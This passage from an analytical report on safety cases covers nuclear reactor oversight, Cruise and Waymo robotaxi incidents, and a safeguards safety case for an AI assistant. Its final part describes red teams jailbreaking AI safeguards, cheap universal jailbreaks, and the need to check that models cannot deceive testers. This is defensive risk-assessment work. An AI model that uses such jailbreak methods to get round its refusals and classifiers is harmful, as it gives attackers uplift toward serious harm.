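The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to look for improvements to its oversight, and a presidential order in May 2025 required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the average number.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records two changes to the action matrix that the commissioners approved in January 2026. Several White results together no longer put a plant in Column 3, and White findings that operators identify themselves no longer move a plant to another column, although inspectors still follow them up. The second change is sensible because it removes a penalty for looking for faults.

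The first is harder to defend. The NRC considers unplanned power changes and safety system failures to be leading indicators, but neither has a Yellow threshold because the agency couldn't tie them directly to risk. Under the new rule, these indicators can't move a plant beyond Column 2, however bad they get or however many others are White. Practical drift would appear as several small declines at once. The operator must still analyse these declines together if they affect the same area of safety, but they no longer trigger the wider inspection.

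On 25 March 2026, the commissioners also voted to reduce inspections. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, these and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC now conducts one of its engineering inspections every three years instead of every year. The NRC staff proposal, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), also ends the separate inspection that checks whether operators report their indicators correctly, and moves its important parts into other inspections. Those checks had found very few errors that would have moved a plant to another column.

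NRC staff first planned to redesign the indicators and then cut the inspections that better indicators would make unnecessary. They dropped the redesign after the industry pointed out that the agency already had access to plant data. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that new guidance on which inspection findings to record took effect on 18 May. The staff proposal had drawn a formal internal objection on this point.

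### Whether the indicators warn early

Before launching the scheme, the NRC tested its indicators on 17 reactors it had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less effective for those in the middle. Some reactors had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator measured. In a separate test, the indicator for radioactive releases did not turn White for any of the six good performers, but it also did not turn White for seven of the eleven poor ones.

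Davis-Besse in Ohio was one of the reactors the NRC had rated average. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The oversight process, then almost two years old, had not singled out the plant. A leakage indicator is poorly suited to detecting this kind of damage, because a leak well below the limit is rated Green no matter how long it corrodes the steel.

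The NRC replies that the indicators were never meant to cover everything. It expects a few serious events with "little or no advanced indication of declining performance", and it relies on inspectors to find problems that the indicators miss. This is a good answer as long as there is enough inspection, so the 38% cut matters. The NRC is keeping at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and the commissioners asked for data showing that staff could still catch declines as early as possible after any cuts.

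The NRC justifies the cuts with 25 years of results. The average number of indicators outside Green fell by 86% from 2000–2014 to 2015–2024. Scrams have roughly halved since the scheme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

The fall in indicators outside Green could mean that plants are safer, that the thresholds have become easy to meet, or both. The NRC's count of possible accident precursors is better evidence. It fell by about 60% under fairly consistent criteria, so the fleet has probably become safer. This doesn't show that the indicators would reveal one plant's decline in time, and the NRC says the precursor trend doesn't measure the performance of any single reactor.

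The indicators now rarely distinguish one plant from another. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The White threshold for scrams is still 3, although it was meant to identify plants that were unusual in the 1990s. Tightening it would restore some of the early warning without changing the Yellow and Red thresholds, which are based on risk.

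Both schemes also count shutdowns that can be the safe choice. Industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams might make reactor operators hesitate to shut down. The NRC tried an alternative indicator for six months but kept the original because the alternative would probably have missed some scrams. Pilots could face a similar pressure, since a precautionary engine shutdown counts towards the limit.

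### What depends on a large, stable fleet

The ETOPS limits work best for engines that fly in large numbers and change slowly. The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires 250,000 engine-hours for an airplane-engine combination to qualify on service experience. At a shutdown rate equal to the 180-minute limit, only five shutdowns would be expected in that time. The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer has relevant experience from another airplane, and for the Boeing 777 it introduced a way to gain approval without prior service. A new type therefore needs other evidence, such as design analysis and testing, until it has flown enough for its shutdown rate to be informative.

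Using a 12-month average also assumes that engines change little from year to year. For a robotaxi company that updates its software every month, the average would combine data from twelve versions, and good results from eleven of them could mask a danger in the newest.

The NRC's White thresholds define normal performance by what most of the fleet achieves, so setting them requires many comparable plants. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspection several months after a scram examines much the same plant. The NRC is developing a separate oversight programme for advanced reactors, which have neither a large fleet nor a long record.

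The deadlines, the named officials and the rule that inspections go ahead even after a good quarter would work for a single machine. A company with a small or fast-changing fleet could adopt them immediately, but it would need another source for its thresholds.

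## Robotaxi incidents, recalls and suspended permits

For driverless taxis, American regulators have no equivalent of the engine shutdown limit. No incident count automatically restricts a fleet, so companies and officials decide case by case whether to restrict one. Cruise lost its California permits three weeks after a single accident in 2023. Waymo kept its service running in Austin, Texas, although its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software fix. Neither company has published its full safety case, so identifying which claims failed requires some inference.

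### The Cruise accident

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h).

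According to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023), department officials met Cruise the day after the accident and saw a video that ended at the car's first stop. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. They learned this from another government agency, asked for the remaining footage and received it on 13 October. Lawyers hired to investigate the company's conduct reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but that connection problems interrupted it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging.

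On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. In its order, the DMV cited the car's behaviour and also Cruise's failure to disclose it, because the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

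### Which claim failed, and what could have shown it

A safety case for a driverless car has to include the claim that the car does not make injuries worse after a collision. That depends on the car correctly choosing whether to stay put or clear the lane. Cruise's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is often sensible.

Counting injuries would almost certainly not have exposed the fault in time. In its November 2023 recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar accident would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles without new software. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, so the expected number of such accidents was 0.05 to 0.5, and the chance of having none was 61% to 95%.

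A leading indicator would have had a better chance of revealing the problem early. Cruise could have reviewed every minor collision and counted how often the software misjudged the point of impact, and how often a car moved off after contact without accounting for every person it had just been tracking. But to choose these measures, someone would first have had to consider that a person could be under the car.

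NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had already opened an investigation into Cruise over pedestrian safety before the suspension, according to GM Authority's *California Suspends GM's Cruise Driverless Operations In San Francisco* (2023). Cruise had also updated its software after two incidents with emergency vehicles, according to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023). However, a count of blocked fire engines is a very weak indicator of what a car does after a collision.

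The failure to disclose is easier to measure, because a company can track how long regulators wait for the complete record of an accident. In this case they waited 11 days, and they got the footage only because someone else had told them it existed.

Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. It then recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report about the collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

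California required Cruise to demonstrate "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies" before it would lift the suspension. The order contains no measurement or deadline, and the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that a suspension has no set length. These open terms left officials free to judge an unfamiliar fault, but Cruise could not know in advance what evidence would be enough.

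### A software release and a stopped bus

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop.

Waymo's cars are also designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo explains this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

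| Date | Event | Days since first known pass |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring records a car that slows for a bus and then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report from Atlanta | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix | 38 |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix and writes to the Austin school district | 44 |
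| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 20 November | The district demands a halt during school travel hours | 59 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer | 112 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate | 410 |

The cause was specific to one release, so a rollback might have removed it sooner. Waymo's chronology includes no rollback or restriction in the 18 days between the decision to send out a fix and the end of installation. The company should have to explain why it chose to keep driving with a known fault.

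### Who held the indicator

The Austin school district kept a public count of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its school buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Police check the video before they issue a $300 citation. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

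Waymo also counted stop-arm passes, and its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate. Waymo could work out its exposure, the number of times its cars had met a stopped bus. The district knew only how many passes the cameras on its own buses had recorded, not how many Waymo cars had stopped correctly.

Federal officials had neither number when they opened their investigation. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, taken from news coverage, and no manufacturer reports. The investigators thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving two million miles a week. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the missing exposure data, its safety metrics and its processes for grounding the fleet. Waymo's answers on exposure are not public.

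### Did the fix work?

The district wrote that five of the 19 passes had happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working". That conclusion was premature, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The latest of these passes was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November.

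The passes after 17 November are better evidence. One happened on 1 December (Claims Journal, 2025). The district's total reached 24 by mid-January and 25 by early March.

At the autumn rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have recorded about eight passes in the five and a half school weeks between 17 November and mid-January. It recorded five. If the rate had not changed, five or fewer would still occur about 17% of the time, so these weeks do not show that the fix helped. From mid-January to early March, the district would have recorded about 11 at the autumn rate, but it recorded at most one, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 such periods. Something had clearly improved by then, unless Waymo's cars were meeting far fewer buses.

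The improvement may not have come from the November fix. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, so at least seven of the first 19 Austin passes were not linked to it. A fix can remove one cause completely and still leave the total number of passes too high. The safety case should claim that cars remain stopped for school buses, and every pass counts against that claim, whatever its cause.

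The pass on 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had been right to stop, so another update to its traffic prediction would not have prevented this pass. Waymo needed an indicator for its remote staff, such as the share of school bus questions they answer wrongly.

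Waymo and the district had also tested the cars together in early December, running two Waymo cars with seven district buses in the district's car park for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test. A test this small is useful for checking a known fault, but two cars in a car park are unlikely to reproduce a failure that occurred about once every five days across the whole Austin fleet.

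### The 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

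Austin's school district counted 19 passes before the completion date and six after it, whereas most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after that date. If NHTSA's count includes all 19, it must also include at least 20 later incidents, at least 14 of which are missing from the district's total. But it is uncertain how much the two counts overlap. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing lists eight Austin citations and that the total is confidential.

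The two counts may also measure different things. NHTSA counts passing a bus that is preparing to load or has almost finished loading, while the district counts violations of Texas law. NHTSA had demanded detailed records from Waymo in December, so later incidents may have been more likely to be reported to it. That could raise its count even if the cars had become no more dangerous.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a pass is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. A fair test would compare passes per thousand encounters before and after the fix, using the same definitions for both periods. Waymo could publish these rates by software version and separately mark the passes that followed a remote assistant's answer.

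### The request to stop at school hours

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

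Waymo filed the recall but kept operating its robotaxis. The school district's police chief said the company "respectfully declined to stop operating" because it disagreed with the district's risk assessment (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo believed its recent software changes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

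Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. In 2026 it limited freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for software that could drive into closed construction zones, according to NHTSA. It also tightened its weather limits after finding that cars might enter flooded roads. It had no finished fix in either case. It thought it had one for the school buses, but the pass on 1 December, the day before the Safety Board met, was a good reason to doubt this.

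The demand for a citywide halt of eight hours a day was blunt, and perfect compliance is probably impossible to guarantee. UL 4600 allows smaller restrictions. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets when buses were scheduled to stop there, or required a second remote assistant to agree before a car passed any bus. It could have lifted these limits after a set number of encounters in which no car passed a bus.

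The fines gave Waymo little reason to do so. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had paid all 25 tickets on time, a total of $7,500 at $300 each. According to School Transportation News, only 1% of ticketed drivers in Austin offend again. Unlike a human driver, who can learn from one ticket, a company has to make a change that works in every car.

### Waymo's safety case and its average

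Waymo set out its approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The supporting argument covers the vehicle's hardware and software, its behaviour on the road and its operation in service, and Waymo intends to keep building confidence in the argument after launch. The school bus recall illustrates part of this process. Field monitoring revealed the fault, one committee approved the fix and a higher board decided on the recall.

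The board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were better than people around school buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). When Waymo announced the recall, he also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (The Robot Report).

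American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January, and none of Austin's recorded passes led to a collision. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, taking them off the road for eight hours a day could do harm, because people would make some of those trips in more dangerous cars.

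However, a low average crash rate does not show that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses. Austin's cameras now record about 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would make about 54 in a 36-week school year, or one in every 130. They would pass illegally less often than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 130 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. Waymo may know whether they do, but nobody outside the company can check.

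The absence of collisions is also weak evidence, because after 25 passes without one, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 11% (95% confidence limit). The true figure is surely much lower, since human drivers make millions of these passes, but Waymo's own record is too short to show it.

Waymo used a more specific comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison is better evidence about that moment than any average, but it assumes the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars should behave near schools when children are arriving.

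A good average safety record is a reason to allow a service, and perhaps to keep it running while engineers repair a fault, but it cannot make a false claim in the safety case true. In Austin, Waymo could have run the same service with extra limits around buses, so the choice was not just between Waymo and human drivers. By issuing a recall, the company accepted that a specific failure needed correction even though it considered its overall record excellent.

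### Who must report and who may suspend

A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, the most serious within five days. It does not require them to report an illegal pass that ends without a crash. NHTSA can demand further records during an investigation. If a company withholds them, the agency can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it does not license robotaxi services. The NTSB has no enforcement powers.

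Permission to operate therefore comes mostly from the states. California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately, and a company's request for a hearing does not delay the suspension. The state's Public Utilities Commission shares jurisdiction over robotaxis. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must report the notice to the DMV. This gives the DMV a count of violations as well as crashes, although no particular number triggers a suspension.

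Texas has barred local authorities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so the school district could issue fines but could not order Waymo off the road. A 2025 law gave the state's motor vehicle department power to authorise, restrict or suspend operators of driverless vehicles. Companies did not need this authorisation until 2026, after most of the school bus passes in Austin.

The UN's new rules on automated driving, which a working party agreed in January 2026, are closer to a safety case with field monitoring. Manufacturers must write a safety case, maintain an externally audited safety management system, and monitor their vehicles in service. They report safety-relevant events to the authority that approved the vehicle type, which can withdraw approval. Countries that apply the rules still decide whether and where such vehicles may carry passengers.

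Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and allows them to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold information they are required to provide, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to death or serious injury. A company that behaved as Cruise did could face prosecution as well as suspension.

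The Act also addresses the dispute over averages. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. An average like Waymo's is good evidence of safer roads, but weaker evidence that the vehicles match careful and competent drivers, who do not pass stopped school buses even though many other drivers do.

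## A safety case for an AI assistant's misuse safeguards

An AI assistant's safeguards can weaken without the developer changing anything. Someone may find a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model so that it answers requests it should refuse. Once they post it online, anyone can use it, and a safety case that was sound at release may be false a week later.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant that is meant to hold up under these conditions. The team included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the institute wanted to know how to measure safeguards and where to set the thresholds, so that test results could determine whether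 a model stays in service.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker much, or that safeguards keep attackers from using its capabilities. The hypothetical assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so its developer needs the second kind.

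### The claim and its supports

The top claim concerns uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that comes from using the assistant. Clymer and colleagues express uplift as expected harm per year, such as deaths or financial damage, and the developer claims that it stays below a threshold T. The attackers are novices who work alone, have little or no relevant experience and have less than $30,000. In shortened form, the argument is:

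- Claim: the assistant adds no more than T to the expected harm from a class of attacks.
  - Claim: it could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
  - Claim: with safeguards and the developer's policies in place, its help along that route stays below T.
    - Claim: the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - Claim: the developer's tests do not underestimate the risk one month ahead.
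    - Claim: the estimated risk one month ahead is below T.
  - Claim: the developer keeps the safeguards in place.

The safeguards are barriers against misuse. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate AI models called classifiers screen requests and answers. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

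### From red-team effort to a cost curve

The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to attack its safeguards and report what they find. Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Each member then tries to get useful answers to these requests from the protected assistant. The developer grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means an answer is as helpful as the assistant would give without safeguards.

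Each member's results form a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

If the developer banned red-team accounts, the red team would spend much of the test locked out. Instead, the developer tells members when they would have been banned and adds the time they would have lost. A second red team estimates this delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

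Daily retraining is also too slow for a test. A red-team member with a working jailbreak could get through all the requests in an afternoon, while a real novice can use only a few answers a day and might lose the jailbreak overnight. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The curve is useful only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want skilled contractors who earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might want the model released. The red team must also be able to search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as a novice could.

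Red-team tests already collect some of the necessary data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defences, participants report how long they took to develop each attack. A developer that used these self-reported times in a safety case should check some of them against its logs.

### From the cost curve to a yearly risk

The uplift model converts evasion time into expected harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful attempt, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time *t* that novices are willing to spend. The probability of success after time *t* is *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) without the assistant, *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) with an unprotected assistant and *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) with a protected one. The yearly risks are:

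R(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

R(post) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Each risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average probability of success. The uplift is R(post) − R(none).

The red team's curve determines *p*ₚₒₛₜ. Suppose a novice can use the answers to *Q* requests a day, and evading safeguards for *r* requests takes a total time of *E*(*r*). Then:

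*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

A novice facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, but takes longer. Fewer novices have the patience to get far, so the risk falls.

The numbers in this example are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion in damage, and T is $50 million a year. A novice can use one answer a day, and the safeguards add one day per request. Every stage of an attempt therefore takes twice as long, so a novice makes as much progress in four months with the safeguards as in two months without them.

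| Time spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 20% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 8 months | 10% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.23% | 1.35% | 0.37% |
| Expected damage per year | | $46 million | $270 million | $74 million |

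Without safeguards, the assistant's uplift is $224 million, far above T. Safeguards reduce this to $28 million, so the developer can release the assistant if current risk is the only test.

The first formula contains a clear misprint. It calculates the risk without the assistant from *p*ₚᵣₑ, although the definitions call for *p*ₙₒₙₑ and the text describes the calculation correctly. In the example, R(none) would then be $270 million and the protected assistant's uplift would be minus $196 million. Anyone who copies the formula into a spreadsheet will find that even an assistant with no safeguards has an uplift of zero and passes any threshold.

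The model also lacks a lower limit for *p*ₚₒₛₜ. With very strong safeguards, it predicts that novices will keep wasting time on jailbreaks and do worse than if the assistant did not exist. Real novices would give up and work without it. The developer should therefore never set *p*ₚₒₛₜ below *p*ₙₒₙₑ, or the time that some novices supposedly waste will offset real uplift for others.

### A threshold for evasion time

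Evasion time qualifies as an indicator under UL 4600, but expected damage would not because it is not a measurement. In the example, the uplift reaches T when the time added per request falls from one day to about 0.8 days. The developer can use 0.8 days as the threshold for a leading indicator.

The average time per request can be misleading, though. Suppose the test has 30 requests. One red team works around the safeguards separately for each request, taking a day each time. Another spends 30 days finding a universal jailbreak, which works on any request, and then gets all 30 answers at once. Both average one day per request, but the second team could get its next thousand answers with no extra work, so the safeguards would delay long misuse attempts by only a month. If that jailbreak keeps working, the uplift is about $118 million instead of $28 million.

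The developer must therefore consider the shape of the curve and how quickly they would notice and fix a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that extending the curve is difficult and recommend testing continuously, so that the developer has less to extrapolate.

### Three policies and a grace period

The developer commits to three policies:

1. It tests the assistant's capabilities and safeguards before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below T.
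2. It keeps testing the safeguards while the assistant is in service. The red team may search for months and use anything that has appeared online.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

The one-month grace period is the time a developer allows itself between a warning and an effective correction. Clymer and colleagues call its length arbitrary. They check whether a month is short enough by simulating what happens if the safeguards fail completely.

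In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. The researchers run the simulation many times and calculate the yearly risk at each point in time.

The risk rises quickly but not instantly, because an attempt takes weeks or months even with the assistant's full help. With the example settings, the risk passes T three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that notices the jailbreak at once and takes a month to respond will finish two months before that point. Even if it cannot repair the safeguards, it can restrict access in time.

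The code printed with the paper seems to count some progress twice. It adds a novice's chance of success when the jailbreak appears to a later chance that already includes it. In the $1 billion example, an eight-month attempt that ends one month after the jailbreak should succeed 2.5% of the time, but the code would give about 4.1%. If the published simulation has the same error, it overstates the risk, which would actually take longer than three months to pass T.

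### What has to start the month

Clymer and colleagues state the claim about correction in two ways. The month begins when the developer identifies "risk increasing towards the threshold" according to their summary, but "risk above the threshold" according to the full safety case.

Only the first version can support the top claim. Under the second version, the risk may stay above T for a month even if the developer follows its policy perfectly, and the top claim would be false for that month. The third policy fits the first version because it starts with a prediction.

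However, a sudden failure produces no gradual increase in risk to detect, so the developer needs to keep the risk far enough below T in advance. It has to estimate what the risk would be a month from now if the safeguards failed today, and treat any estimate above T as a violation.

The $1 billion example fails this test. (The calculation assumes a 0.1% chance of success after one month with an unprotected assistant, and straight lines between the other points.)

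| Time since the safeguards failed | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $28 million |
| 1 week | $40 million |
| 13 days | $50 million |
| 1 month | $81 million |
| 8 months or more | $224 million |

The current uplift is little more than half of T, so the first policy permits release. But the uplift would pass T in 13 days, so a one-month grace period is too long. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards or promise to respond within a week. The three-month figure in the published simulation depends on that simulation's settings and does not apply to other assistants.

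The two periods also start at different times, the three months when the jailbreak appears and the grace period when the developer learns of it. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the red team finds it, a correction one month later comes too late. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues seem to count detection time as part of the month, but they leave it out of the claim itself. A developer should set separate limits for detection and correction, and test detection by checking how long known jailbreaks circulated before its staff found them.

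Novices also keep the answers they already have when a developer fixes its safeguards. If the developer in the example restores its safeguards after a month, the uplift stays at $81 million for another month, because everyone who finishes in that time had the full benefit of the jailbreak. Some effect lasts eight months, and in total the failure adds about $16 million in expected damage.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what T limits. If T is a ceiling on the current yearly rate, the developer violates it for months. If T is a budget for the whole year, one such failure brings the total to about $44 million, which is within the budget, but two bring it to about $61 million. The simulation tracks the yearly rate, so the first interpretation fits it better. A developer that prefers the second should say so before release.

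### More attempts and uncertain estimates

The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. This is doubtful, because people who read about a jailbreak in the news also learn that the assistant can help them.

The assumption matters less for the grace period than it seems to, because people drawn in by the jailbreak also need time to finish. In the example, nobody finishes in under two months, so newcomers cannot affect the risk during the first month. But if the number of new attempts doubled and the developer never corrected the fault, the uplift would eventually reach $494 million instead of $224 million. Newcomers may also continue their attempts after a correction.

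The uplift model also assumes that releasing the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. If the protected assistant raised attempts in the example from 20 to 26 a year, its uplift would exceed T even though nobody had found a new jailbreak.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles this better. Its risk models have separate factors for the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, and AI can raise both the number of attacks and their success rate. Clymer and colleagues could add this to their model by using a larger *a* for R(post) than for R(none).

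Finding the right value would be harder. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time novices will spend and the success rate without the assistant. The number of attempts and the damage multiply everything else, so if both are twice as high as the experts think, the uplift in the example is $112 million. Red-team data cannot correct such an error because red teams measure only how long it takes to evade safeguards.

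Developers can reduce this problem by showing the uncertainty in experts' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) represents these estimates as probability distributions and samples from them many times to produce a range for the total risk. The developer could then require, for instance, a 90% probability that the uplift is below T. Developers can also replace estimates with experiments. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should study human users to measure how much a model adds to what people can do with conventional tools. Such studies can safely cover only parts of an attack, and they cannot measure how many people will attempt one.

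Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That is reasonable for comparing safeguards, since the same *a* and *D* apply to each option, but less reassuring when the developer uses the model to decide that a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative estimates will "cry wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

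Expert judgement also supports other claims, such as that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. The developer must also assume that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in service. Clymer and colleagues argue that the language models of early 2025 could not reliably deceive their testers, but a developer would have to check this again for each new model.

### What red teams have measured

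AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required to find them had grown. Expert testers took 40 times longer to find one for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that a jailbreak for biological misuse took the team about five hours on one model, while jailbreaks for other harmful categories on the same model took about ten minutes. An effort curve for one route to harm is therefore a poor guide to another, so the developer has to show that no other route matters.

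Five hours would be far too little for the $1 billion example, because if a universal jailbreak took novices only that long and kept working, the uplift would be almost the same as with no safeguards. Novices would probably take much longer than experts, and bans and daily retraining would slow them further. But the safety case is designed to use the red team's times as a lower limit for novices. A developer that wanted to account for the difference in skill would need evidence of its size.

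The safeguards of more recent models vary widely in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, less than 1% of the $30,000 limit in the definition of a novice.

These tests start the argument, but a developer still has to connect them to a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety framework 25% for proof that its measures for deployed models are sufficient. The framework lists possible tests, including measuring attackers' success with a given level of resources, but leaves the decision to an internal advisory group.

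### The suspension of Fable 5

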